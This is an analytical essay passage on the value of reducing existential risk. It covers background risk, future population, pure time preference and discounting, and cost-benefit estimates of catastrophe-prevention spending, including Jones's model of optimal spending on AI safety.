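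Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if Earth could support a population of a billion people for another billion years, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that this calculation treats the cut as a reduction in cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once in those ten million centuries. For the chance of surviving them all to reach even one in 100 million, the risk would have to average about 1.8 in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%. The present generation has little control over risks so far ahead. But this objection, too, depends on later risk being high. If the world becomes safe after this century, a cut in this century's risk raises the chance of a very long future by almost the same amount.

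The role of background risk, meaning the risk from every danger that a programme leaves alone, is clearest in a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. In 2017 they considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% of its level. They assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, which gives 10^16 future life-years. On the highest of their risk estimates, a 2% chance of biological extinction per century, the programme removes 0.02 percentage points of risk and each life-year costs

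$250 billion / (0.0002 × 10^16) = $0.125.

If total risk is 20% per century, preventing a biological catastrophe no longer secures a million years. The same 1% cut in biological risk, repeated every century, adds only about 5 billion life-years, at $50 each. If the spending lowers biological risk in this century alone, which Thorstad thinks is more realistic, it adds 1 billion life-years at $250 each. That is two and a half times worse than his benchmark of about $100 per life-year for the best global health programmes. The biological programme was 800 times better than this benchmark on the assumption that preventing a catastrophe would secure a million years.

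This recalculation makes the programme look better by using the 2% estimate, which Greaves and MacAskill discarded as flawed. On the two methods they kept, the final cost is at least $35,000 per life-year. But the recalculation also makes the programme look worse through its assumed background risk, which strongly affects the cost. With a biological risk of 0.5% per century, the cost is $1,000 per life-year if total risk is 20%, but $50 if total risk is 1%.

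The remaining objection, which applies even if humanity becomes safe, is that there may be far fewer future people than many estimates assume. Those estimates have the population staying near 10 billion or growing to fill whatever space is available. But the world's average fertility has fallen to around 2.3 children per woman, and it is well below two in most rich countries. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, whose projections Thorstad uses, find that if the world average settles at 1.66, no more than 20 to 30 billion people have yet to be born. MacAskill's illustration, in which humanity lasts another five hundred million years on Earth, has 50 million billion future people. Greaves and MacAskill's AI programme would match bednets if there were about 25 billion future lives, so it would still do slightly better at the upper end of the projection.

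Projections that run for centuries are very uncertain. Groups with high birth rates could make up a growing share of the population. Thorstad replies that their birth rates are falling too, and that children don't reliably copy their parents' family size. Populations of digital minds, if they are possible, might follow different patterns.

Population growth also matters in optimistic scenarios. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared a $1 million health programme with a $1 million programme to help humanity survive the next thousand years, after which it would spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, the safety programme does more good if risk during the expansion is below 1.34% per century. If settlers instead spend a thousand years filling each new planet before moving on, as Thorstad assumes, the threshold drops to 0.145%.

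Low population growth also affects Parfit's comparison of the two wars. In *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden accept that all future well-being counts equally but question his assumption that the population would recover from a catastrophe short of extinction. If it never recovered, avoiding smaller disasters would matter much more than Parfit's argument implies, and avoiding extinction would matter less by comparison.

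The forum response *There's a typo in the title of this post* argues that none of these are mistakes in moral mathematics. Both sides add up expected well-being in the same way but disagree about how risk and population will change. The criticism is fair for cumulative and background risk, since Thorstad's corrections have a large effect only if later risk stays high. The population objection is a separate empirical claim that would reduce the value of the future even in a perfectly safe world.

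### Whether higher risk weakens the incentive to prevent it

Growiec and Prettner also argue that, because extinction risk acts as a discount rate, greater awareness of it makes people less willing to prevent it. People who come to believe that the yearly hazard, h, is higher give less weight to later years, so they find investments that pay off later less attractive. Growiec and Prettner count safety among these investments, and on their view, neglecting it may raise the risk further.

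The reasoning holds for most long-term investments. A sea wall that will protect a city a century from now is worth a fifth less if there is a 20% chance that nobody will be alive to benefit. But the wall doesn't change the risk h, whereas a safety programme is meant to lower it. Growiec and Prettner's model has no way to spend money on reducing h, so the effect on prevention is inferred from greater impatience in general, not derived from a choice about how much risk to accept.

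To test the inference, suppose that people face one danger they can reduce and other dangers they can't, and that the others add up to a hazard of 0.1% a year. With no pure time preference, the future is worth 1/h years of present well-being, where h is the total hazard. The table shows how many years a permanent reduction in the first danger adds:

| Yearly hazard from the danger | Remove it completely | Halve it | Cut it by 0.05 percentage points |
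|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 91 | 43 | not possible |
| 0.1% | 500 | 167 | 167 |
| 0.3% | 750 | 150 | 36 |
| 1% | 909 | 76 | 4 |

A programme that removes the danger is more valuable the larger the danger is. One that halves the danger also becomes more valuable at first, but loses value once the danger is more than about 1.4 times as large as all the others combined, because the remaining half soon ends the future that the programme helped to save. Only a programme that cuts the danger by a fixed amount loses value throughout as the danger grows, as in the Simple Model. When the dangers that people can't reduce grow, the incentive to reduce this one always weakens. If those dangers rose from 0.1% to 0.3% a year, removing a danger of 0.1% would add 83 years instead of 500.

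The inference fails most clearly for a transition risk, which humanity faces only once. A programme that cuts this risk by a tenth is worth ten times as much when the risk is 10% as when it is 1%, because it removes ten times as much risk and the years after the transition are no more dangerous.

Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for people who believe a programme will lower the risk, since they could approve it and revise their estimate of the risk downwards at the same time. The paper treats this as a special case, but people usually fund prevention because they believe it will work. The paradox therefore applies mainly to people who expect the danger to persist whatever they do.

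The paper's suggestion that this mechanism explains why governments spend so little on prevention today is also doubtful. Growiec and Prettner observe that political decisions are made as if extinction risk were about zero. A government that believes this has no reason to discount the future because of extinction. The extra impatience could arise only if voters came to accept that the danger was real but doubted that anyone could reduce it.

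## Pure time preference: counting later well-being for less

Thorstad gives every future person full weight, so his objection is no longer persuasive if later centuries are safe. Pure time preference, δ, reduces the value of the future even if those centuries are safe. At a constant 1% a year, the effective horizon never exceeds 100 years, so a funder who accepts that rate has little reason to care whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a billion.

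Most moral philosophers think δ should be zero, while many economists use a positive value. Both groups can agree that later people may be richer or may never exist. They disagree about whether later well-being should count for less even after accounting for those possibilities.

### Why most philosophers choose zero

The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that, from an impartial point of view, the value of people's happiness does not depend on when they live. Ramsey called discounting later well-being "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Opponents of utilitarianism often agree. John Rawls, their best-known figure in the twentieth century, saw no grounds for pure time preference, as the philosopher Andreas Mogensen notes in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*.

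The main argument made by opponents of pure time preference is that when people live is no reason to give their well-being less weight. The philosopher Simon Caney points out that living later does not make people less deserving or their needs less pressing. On his view, giving them less weight resembles discrimination by race or sex.

Parfit, who wrote a 1992 paper against the social discount rate with the economist Tyler Cowen, gave an example quoted in the essay *Chasing Infinities*. A person learns at twenty-one that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a benefit 2,000 years away has about one 440-millionth of the weight of the same benefit today. If the cancer shortens the person's life by sixty years, then on the evening of Cleopatra's dinner those years would have counted for as much as about four seconds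 of life at the time.

The table shows how many lives at a later date count as much as one life today:

| δ | In 100 years | In 500 years | In 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.5% | 1.6 | 12 | 147 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 145 | 21,000 |
| 1.5% | 4.4 | 1,710 | 2.9 million |
| 5% | 132 | 39 billion | 1.5 × 10^21 |

*Chasing Infinities* describes a choice between saving ten lives today and a million lives in 500 years. Anyone with a constant δ above about 2.3% has to save the ten. A lower rate only postpones this kind of result. At 0.1%, it takes 20,000 years instead of 2,000 to reach the exchange rate in Cleopatra's case.

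One reader of the essay commented that he would save the ten anyway, because he wouldn't believe a promise about what will happen in 500 years. That is a reason to doubt that the benefit will arrive, not to give it less weight if it does. Parfit and Cowen argued that most apparent support for discounting is of this kind. Later benefits are often less certain, or go to richer people, but neither certainty nor wealth changes at a steady yearly rate, so an evaluator should allow for each separately.

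### Excessive sacrifice

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave what may be the most widely cited argument for a positive δ. Suppose only the present generation can make an investment that will give every later generation a small benefit, forever. Each unit the present generation gives up reduces its well-being by a finite amount, but if δ is zero, the gains to later generations add up without limit. A larger sacrifice is therefore always better, until the present generation has almost nothing left. Arrow found this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

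He concluded that people with no pure time preference should save at least two-thirds of their income. A simple growth model produces the same figure. If all income comes from capital that earns a constant return R, the best share of income to save is

(R − δ)/(ηR),

where η again measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. With δ at zero, the share is 1/η, which is two-thirds if η = 1.5. If capital earns 5% a year, a δ of 1.5% lowers the share to 47% and a δ of 3% lowers it to 27%.

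A higher η also lowers the share of income people should save. At η = 4, they should save a quarter of their income even with no pure time preference. But a higher η also makes inequality among people alive today matter more. Stern and his colleague Chris Taylor noted that at η = 3, a transfer from a rich person to someone with a fifth of their resources would be worthwhile even if more than 99% of the money were lost on the way, because the poorer person would value an extra pound 5³ = 125 times as much.

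Parfit objected more directly that if we worry that morality asks too much of the present generation, we can limit what any generation has to give up. Discounting reduces the weight of later people even when helping them requires no extra sacrifice. Suppose that, for the same price, we could save either one person in 2126 or fifty people in 2526. Discounting at 1% a year implies that we should save the one person.

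Arrow's argument also assumes an investment that can always put more money to good use, which may not be true of spending on existential risk. Greaves and Tarsney suggest that the best projects might absorb less than 2% of world output, which would leave the present generation far from poverty. A funder could accept Arrow's objection to unlimited saving and still give full weight to the people a safety programme would protect.

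### Ranking futures that never end

Without pure time preference, a future that never ends can have infinite value. If two futures both have infinite value, we can't tell which is better by adding up the well-being in each.

Suppose successive generations have well-being of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. A second future is the same except that the first generation has 1 instead of 0. The second future seems better, because someone is better off and nobody is worse off. But both futures contain infinitely many 0s and 1s, so we could rearrange the generations of one to match the other exactly. If dates make no difference, the two futures are equally good.

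We could avoid this contradiction by requiring impartiality only when a finite number of generations change places. But the economist Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no complete ranking of endless futures can meet this weaker requirement along with two other attractive conditions: that it always favour a change that helps one generation and harms none, and that it be continuous. Continuity means that if one future is better than another, a small enough change to every generation's well-being does not reverse the order.

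In 1960, the economist Tjalling Koopmans showed that any ranking of futures that meets a short list of plausible conditions must involve impatience. One condition is stationarity: if two futures have the same first period, removing that period and moving everything else one period earlier must not change which future is better. Adding the assumption that each period contributes to value independently leads to a discounted sum with a constant rate.

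These results only weakly support the rates that economists use. They apply to endless futures, but if the yearly extinction risk stays above some fixed positive level and well-being per year has an upper limit, the expected total is finite even without discounting. The theorems also don't set a minimum rate. A δ of one part in a trillion per year would satisfy Koopmans's conditions and take less than 0.1% off the value of the next billion years.

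An evaluator can also give up one of the other conditions. For example, they could rank one future above another whenever its running total of well-being eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. This rule treats dates alike when well-being is swapped between finitely many of them, but it cannot compare futures whose totals keep overtaking each other.

### What people seem to prefer

Some economists would rather base δ on people's behaviour than on moral theory. Interest rates partly reflect how much people want to be paid for waiting, and a democratic government might have reason to respect that preference. Ramsey thought δ should ideally be zero, but he kept it in his formulas partly because real savers may have a positive δ.

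But savers mostly make choices about their own lives and families. People born in 2300 cannot lend or borrow today, so interest rates don't reflect their interests. *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across generations* (2019), a post on Marginal Revolution, an economics blog that Cowen co-writes, makes a related distinction between discounting within one life and discounting across generations. Someone might badly want their basketball team to win the title in 2022 and care much less about a win in 2030. If we judge outcomes by how well they satisfy people's preferences, that wish counts, even if the person has no good reason for it. But the wish is about that person's own life and doesn't show that a stranger's suffering matters less in 2030.

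Surveys test more directly whether people discount other people's lives. In a study by Shane Frederick, reviewed in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021), 64% of respondents said a death from pollution in a hundred years would be as bad as one next year. Critics of discounting often cite that result. But when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would need to save in a hundred years to be as good as saving 100 now, the median answer was 324, which implies a δ of about 1.2% a year.

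He also offered a choice of either saving 55 lives now and 105 in 25 years, or saving 100 now and 50 in 25 years. The second option saves ten fewer lives, but 54% chose it. Someone who cares only about how many lives are saved and when would choose it only if their δ were at least 0.8%.

Lloyd suggests that people may think two deaths equally bad and still feel a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one. Frederick was more cautious, noting that the wording may have implied that later lives should count for less, and that respondents may have doubted the later lives would be saved. If they did doubt this, their answers could reflect ordinary uncertainty, which the comparison already includes through S(t) and the size of the benefit.

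### Concern for those closest to us

A stronger moral argument for discounting is based on relationships. Mogensen points out that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but doesn't think other people have lower moral status. Caney's argument therefore has a gap, because even if living later gives nobody a weaker claim in general, people alive now could still have special reasons to favour those who are nearer to them in time.

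Mogensen's main example is kinship. Most people think parents may favour their children over strangers, and may also favour their grandchildren and great-grandchildren, but to a smaller degree. If this concern fades with each generation, it gives less weight to the well-being of descendants who live later.

Parfit objected that special relationships make no difference when we are inflicting grave harm. Mogensen disagrees, pointing out that many people would divert a runaway trolley from five strangers towards one, but not towards their own child.

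Two other limits of the kinship argument are harder to remove. First, kinship gives no reason to prefer one unrelated stranger to another because of when they live. Many people in rich countries have no close relatives in poor countries, now or in the future. When they choose between development aid today and protecting poor countries from later climate damage, their family ties give them no reason to discount the later benefit. Second, the right discount would differ from person to person, so there would be no single δ for a government to use.

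Mogensen answers both points by treating the whole present generation as the decision-maker. He imagines two mothers whose children are drowning alongside a stranger. The mothers can save two of the three, but only by acting together. Each has a special reason to save her own child, so together they have most reason to save both children. Similarly, everyone alive now may together have more reason to care about the next generation, who are their children, than about later ones.

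This answer applies better to an international climate treaty than to a private donation. A charitable foundation is not the world community, and Mogensen leaves open how that community's reasons affect what its members should do. A donor choosing between bednets for strangers today and safety for strangers in the future may have no kinship reason to discount.

He also thinks most of the discount is optional. A parent may buy a child an expensive present, but may also buy a cheaper one that would do and donate the difference to help children in extreme poverty. Kinship would therefore permit a good deal of discounting but require much less, and a funder who gave later people nearly equal weight would do nothing wrong.

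Lloyd makes the bolder claim that nearness in time always strengthens some duties, regardless of family ties. He imagines a woman trapped in a bunker with the controls of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days and the other 6,000 in seventy years, and she can stop only one. Many people he asked would save the 5,000. If pure time preference were their only reason, this choice would imply a δ of at least 0.26% a year.

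To explain the intuition, Lloyd considers all the events that a person could still affect without changing the past or sending a signal faster than light. The woman and the people in the first town could affect nearly the same events. By the time the second missile fires, another seventy years of events will be beyond anyone's influence. Lloyd argues that the woman shares more possible responsibilities with the people in the first town than with those in the second, and that this gives her a stronger duty towards them, much as friendship would.

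Lloyd's account avoids the common objection to time preference that distance in time should matter no more than distance in space. Two people who need rescuing at the same future moment have the same number of possible responsibilities in common with the rescuer, wherever they are. But Lloyd admits that he cannot yet define precisely how much responsibilities overlap, because space and time may have no end.

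In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2024) doubt that the overlap Lloyd describes could create a special duty. In one of their examples, a divorced man can save either his former wife or his daughter from a fire. He and his former wife have the same duties towards their children, but he should obviously save his daughter. Lloyd avoids this result by considering the responsibilities people could have, not the ones they have. Beard and Kaczmarek find it hard to see why possible responsibilities should matter more. They accept, however, that people can owe each other special concern when they share the burden of working towards a common moral goal, including one that takes several generations to reach.

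### Help that only the present can give

Beard and Kaczmarek base their own argument for discounting on the fact that causes only work forward in time. Later generations cannot help people alive today, so a person in need today depends on people who are alive now, while someone in the year 2300 could benefit from the efforts of everyone who lives between now and then.

Beard and Kaczmarek compare this to a mining disaster in which two shafts are connected by a one-way tunnel. Miners in the first shaft can help people in either shaft, but miners in the second can help only those beside them. If everyone gave equal weight to everyone they could reach, the people in the second shaft would receive more help. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that miners in the first shaft should prioritise people in their own shaft, even though every life has the same value. On their view, fairness requires that everyone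 receives equal care, which is different from everyone caring equally about everyone.

Beard and Kaczmarek also think earlier generations should not have to do most of the work merely because they can do it more cheaply. A miner on her way out of a shaft may be best placed to free everyone she passes, but she can reasonably expect people on the surface to come down and help. They suggest that the present generation should pay for a project only if it would return more than the same money invested at the long-term interest rate. At 2% a year, a project that pays off after a century would have to return more than seven times its cost.

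Later generations may also be richer, which Beard and Kaczmarek treat as a further reason to raise δ. Parfit objected that some later people will still be poor, and that we should not discount their well-being just because their contemporaries are rich. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that those contemporaries will be better placed to help them. But the argument for raising δ is about inequality, so it would favour lowering δ if later people turn out to be poorer. Beard and Kaczmarek accept that a coming catastrophe could even justify a negative rate.

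The argument from shared care depends on later people being able and willing to help. Beard and Kaczmarek acknowledge that they have no answer yet for a case where we know future people won't help. Extinction is an even harder case, because nobody is left afterwards to share the burden and only people who live before it can prevent it. A fair division of work between generations therefore gives us little reason to discount the benefits of preventing a catastrophe in the near future.

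Beard and Kaczmarek think pure time preference weakens the case for reducing existential risk only slightly. That is hard to reconcile with a constant rate, because if later risk is 0.01% a year, a δ of 1% cuts the value of survival from 10,000 years of present well-being to 99. Their argument is stronger when they compare survival with gains in the very distant future. At 1% a year, the next hundred years provide 63% of the value of an endless safe future, while a benefit that begins in a thousand years loses almost all its weight. Discounting therefore favours surviving the near future over preparing for a vast civilisation later, but it also favours benefits that arrive sooner still, including faster technology and aid to people alive today.

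### A constant rate or a declining one

None of the arguments from relationships supports a discount rate that stays constant forever. Parfit noticed that partiality towards descendants adds to the concern we owe everyone. When that extra concern has faded, the ordinary concern remains, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today.

This limits how far the weight can fall. A constant δ of 1.5% gives someone living 500 years from now 1/1,710 of the weight of a person today. To justify that by kinship, we would have to value one of our own as much as 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive. He thinks the weight should never drop below about 1/500. He argues that treating all humanity as one family does not remove the limit, because we could still ask how much more weight to give our own than human strangers discovered on another planet.

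We can write a weight that fades and then levels off as

D(t) = f + (1 − f)e^(−δt),

where f is the lowest weight that later people can have. If f = 1/500 and δ starts at about 1% a year, the effective rate is still 0.77% after 500 years but only 0.02% after a thousand. The table compares the resulting value of the future with the value under a constant 1%, in years of present well-being. It also includes a milder form of partiality, in which the weight levels off at a tenth.

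| Future | No discounting | Constant 1% | Levels off at 1/500 | Levels off at 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% risk in every century | 448 | 82 | 82 | 118 |
| Hazard of 0.01% a year | 10,000 | 99 | 119 | 1,089 |
| Lasts a million years, no other risk | 1 million | 100 | 2,100 | 100,090 |
| Lasts a billion years, no other risk | 1 billion | 100 | 2 million | 100 million |

Extending the future from a million years to a billion adds almost no value if the discount rate is constant, but makes the future nearly a thousand times more valuable if the weight on later well-being never falls below a fixed positive level. The choice between these two forms of discounting matters little if existential risk stays at 20% per century, because humanity is unlikely to survive long enough for them to differ much.

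The same difference appears in Greaves and MacAskill's comparison with bednets. On their restricted estimate, the AI safety programme does less good than bednets at a constant 1% discount rate. If the weight on future well-being levels off at 1/500 instead, the programme achieves about 0.2 lives per $100, eight times the bednet figure. On their main estimate of 10^24 lives, it would still achieve 2 billion lives per $100.

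Lloyd also believes the weight levels off, but possibly at a lower point. He considers a donor who could save one life from malaria for $3,500 or spend the same sum to prevent biological extinction. At $7 for each future life, the second option would add 500 lives. The malaria donation does more good if distant lives have a weight noticeably below 1/500, which Lloyd finds plausible. He and Mogensen therefore disagree at almost exactly the weight where the better option changes. Both rely on intuitions about how many distant people should count as much as one person nearby, and there is no obvious way to measure that.

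A declining rate has its own problem, which is that it can lead people to reverse earlier plans. Suppose the weight levels off at 1/500 and we can save either 100 people in a thousand years or 150 people in 1,100 years. Both groups are so distant that they have nearly the same weight, so we choose the 150. In a thousand years, decision-makers using the same declining rate will see 100 people in immediate danger and 150 who are a century away. They will give the later group a weight of 0.37 and choose the 100. Only a constant rate avoids such reversals while still discounting. The philosopher John Broome thinks it is irrational for policymakers to plan this inconsistently.

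Mogensen replies that consistency is a reasonable demand on one person's beliefs and plans, but different generations have different loyalties and need not agree. Lloyd thinks even one morally perfect person can have conflicting reasons at different times. He imagines a man who wants to fund a museum for his wife, an archaeologist, but knows he will be widowed and later marry a cancer researcher. The man has reason to commit the money now, because he will later have reason to spend it differently. An early generation might also try to bind its successors, for instance by creating a safety institution that they cannot easily close.

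Declining discount rates can still face the original objection to discounting. In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Preston Greene agrees that if any discounting is rational, the rate need not be constant, but he still defends zero as the standard. Uncertainty about the correct rate can also justify using a rate that declines over time, even if every candidate rate is constant, but this argument is separate from the one based on fading partiality.

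### The rates economists and governments use

Economists do not share the near-consensus among philosophers. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed over 200 experts on social discounting. The most common answer for δ was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%, according to the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018). Some high answers pulled the mean above the median.

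The experts agreed much more about the overall social discount rate. More than three-quarters accepted 2%, the median recommendation. An earlier version of *Discounting Disentangled* reports that recommendations ranged from 0% to 10%, but over 90% of the experts found a rate between 1% and 3% acceptable.

This agreement gives little guidance on existential risk. One expert might reach a 2% discount rate entirely from expected growth, while another might combine 1% growth with 1% pure time preference. Both would discount a bridge's benefits at 2%. But growth is no longer a reason to discount when we measure benefits directly in well-being. In a safe world, the first expert would then count the whole future at full value, while the second would give it only about as much total weight as one undiscounted century.

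Nordhaus sets δ, the rate of pure time preference, at 1.5%. Stern effectively sets it at zero, since the 0.1% in his discount rate accounts only for the risk of extinction. The British Treasury's 3.5% discount rate includes 0.5% for pure time preference, which matches the survey median. The reported cut in the Treasury's total rate to 3% does not necessarily mean a lower δ, because a smaller allowance for growth could also account for it.

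The next table shows what these values of δ do to later well-being. The last column assumes a hazard of 0.01% a year.

| Who uses or recommends it | δ | Weight after 100 years | Weight after 500 years | Horizon in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern; most common expert answer | 0 | 100% | 100% | 10,000 |
| Median expert; Treasury's 3.5% rate | 0.5% | 61% | 8% | 196 |
| Mean expert answer | 1.1% | 33% | 0.4% | 90 |
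| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 23% | 0.06% | 66 |

Raising δ from zero to the median answer shortens the horizon by a factor of about 50, and raising it further to Nordhaus's rate shortens it by another factor of three. Whether δ is zero therefore matters more for existential risk than which of the usual positive values an evaluator chooses. Official rates are a poor guide to choosing δ for existential risk, because governments use them mainly to compare projects whose costs and benefits fall within decades. Over 30 years, a δ of 0.5% reduces the weight of a benefit by only 14%.

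## The case for reducing existential risk for the sake of people alive now

A catastrophe that ended humanity would kill everyone alive at the time. If preventing those deaths is enough to justify the cost, a government has reason to act even if it gives no weight to future generations.

On this view, neither pure time preference nor the level of later risk matters much. Someone with 40 years left to live would lose 40 years of well-being in a catastrophe today. Discounting at 1% a year reduces that loss to the equivalent of 33 years, and adding a persistent risk of 20% per century reduces it to about 32. Together, the same two rates reduce a billion-year future to the equivalent of 82 years. The dispute over discounting therefore affects how much a society should spend on safety, but the case for spending something doesn't depend on it.

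### How governments price a small risk of death

Governments already pay for small reductions in the risk of death, for example by installing road safety barriers. To decide how much to pay, they use the value of a statistical life, the sum that people or governments will pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, they would pay $10 million in total and prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million.

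Economists estimate the value of preventing a death by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of dying, or by observing what they do, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation used a main figure of $11.8 million per death prevented, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

### A package of measures for the United States

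Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to events that would kill at least five billion people. They start from Ord's estimates that the next century carries a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe, a 3% risk of an engineered pandemic and a 5% risk of a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the combined risk is 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. The average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

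Most of the risk from nuclear war is not existential. Ord puts the chance that a nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1%, because he expects survivors to recover. Whether humanity recovers is crucial to Parfit's comparison of the two wars, but it makes little difference to the billions of people who would die in either.

The package that Shulman and Thornley propose would cost about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion:

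| Measures | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other pandemic defences | $176 billion |
| A network that monitors water and wastewater for new pathogens | $122 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Nuclear arms control and safeguards | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |

They assume the package lowers the risk of catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at the low figure of $7 million each. To be cautious, they suppose the government pays all the costs at once and receives the whole benefit ten years later. Even at a discount rate of 7% a year, the highest that US agencies use, the benefit is worth $646 billion.

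About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth $517 billion to them. It would break even for them if it lowered the risk by 0.077 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate, which makes the benefits more than five times the costs. With the main value of a statistical life, $11.8 million, and a 3% discount rate, the ratio rises to over 20.

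The result is less secure if the government values years of life instead of lives. At $100,000 for a year of healthy life, a cut of 0.1 points is worth $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At $50,000, a threshold that American health researchers often cite, the package would have to lower the risk by about 0.2 points to be worth its cost.

Most of the spending could be justified without predicting unprecedented disasters, however. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures cost about $30 billion a year. If they achieve that reduction, preventing ordinary pandemics is enough to justify them, and only the $20 billion for nuclear and AI risk needs to be justified by preventing rarer catastrophes. On the cautious assumptions above, that $20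 billion breaks even for living Americans if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 26,000.

### Why not appeal to the far future?

Shulman and Thornley want governments to rely on this argument even if the far-future argument is also sound. Many voters don't believe it would be a great moral loss if future generations never existed. A government that did see it as a great loss could justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, or cut pensions and medical care to pay for safety. Shulman and Thornley argue that no democratic government could keep such policies for long.

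A government that follows cost-benefit analysis asks people to pay roughly what the added safety is worth to them, and US agencies have had to use the method for major regulations since the Reagan administration. Shulman and Thornley explain the present lack of spending as a collective action problem. Anyone who campaigns for a safer world bears much of the burden and receives a tiny share of the benefit, and politicians gain few votes from preventing disasters that voters rarely think about.

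They also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on the far future, because many of the best measures for preventing extinction are also among the cheapest ways to save the lives of people alive today. Once those measures are in place, further ones would achieve less. In their example, one measure cuts a 1% risk from engineered pathogens to 0.5% and a second cuts it to 0.25%, although either measure alone would have cut it by half a percentage point.

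The second measure still halves the remaining risk, though. Someone who thinks a vast future is at stake would consider reducing the risk by another quarter of a percentage point extremely valuable, and so could value the two policies very differently.

Refuges that could help a few survivors rebuild civilisation are harder to justify by the lives they would save now. Shulman and Thornley would base funding for them on how much citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. They argue that advocates for future generations could try to persuade people to give more, but should not ask governments to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

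### Jones's model of spending on AI safety

The economist Charles Jones applies the same reasoning to AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts by valuing a life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American's share of a year's GDP, about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the nearly 4% of GDP that Americans gave up in response to COVID-19, which killed about 0.3% of those at risk.

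The $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole risk. To find out how much they should spend when money removes only part of it, Jones models a single danger that arrives after T years. If people spend a share s of GDP on safety every year until then, the remaining risk is

R = R₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^(sT)].

R₀ is the risk without any spending, and φ (phi) is the largest share of it that spending could remove. The effectiveness of spending, ξ (xi), is the fraction of this removable share that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, R₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both 50%, and T is ten years. Spending a year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

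People in the model spend more on safety until the last dollar costs them as much well-being today as it adds by improving their chance of survival. They discount the future at about 1% a year, and extra consumption loses value quickly as they grow richer (η = 2). Jones gives these results when one assumption changes at a time:

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
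|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

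To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with the initial risk anywhere between zero and 2%, and with wide ranges for the other main assumptions. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP a year. Spending at least 1% was best in 65% of the simulations, and spending nothing was best in 33%, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. When the initial risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

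Counting only one future generation, as large as the present one, triples the value of survival in the model. Average optimal spending in the simulations then rises from 8.1% to 18.4% of GDP, and the share of simulations in which the optimum is zero falls to 15%. If later generations made survival a million times as valuable, optimal spending in the baseline model would exceed 95% of GDP, the kind of sacrifice that Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject.

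One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson 2026). In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending about $100 billion a year is straightforward to justify.

### Whether the recommended spending is worth its cost

The model's recommendations do not fit Jones's opening calculation. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 to each person if a life is valued at $10 million, or about a quarter of the cost.

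The mismatch appears to arise because the model includes the effect of ten years of spending on risk but only one year of lost consumption. With all ten years of lost consumption included, the best level of spending is zero in the baseline and in every other case in the table except the one that counts a future generation, where it is 2.7% of GDP. The original figures would be consistent if people spent the 15.8% in a single year, but the money would then have to be ten times as effective as Jones assumes.

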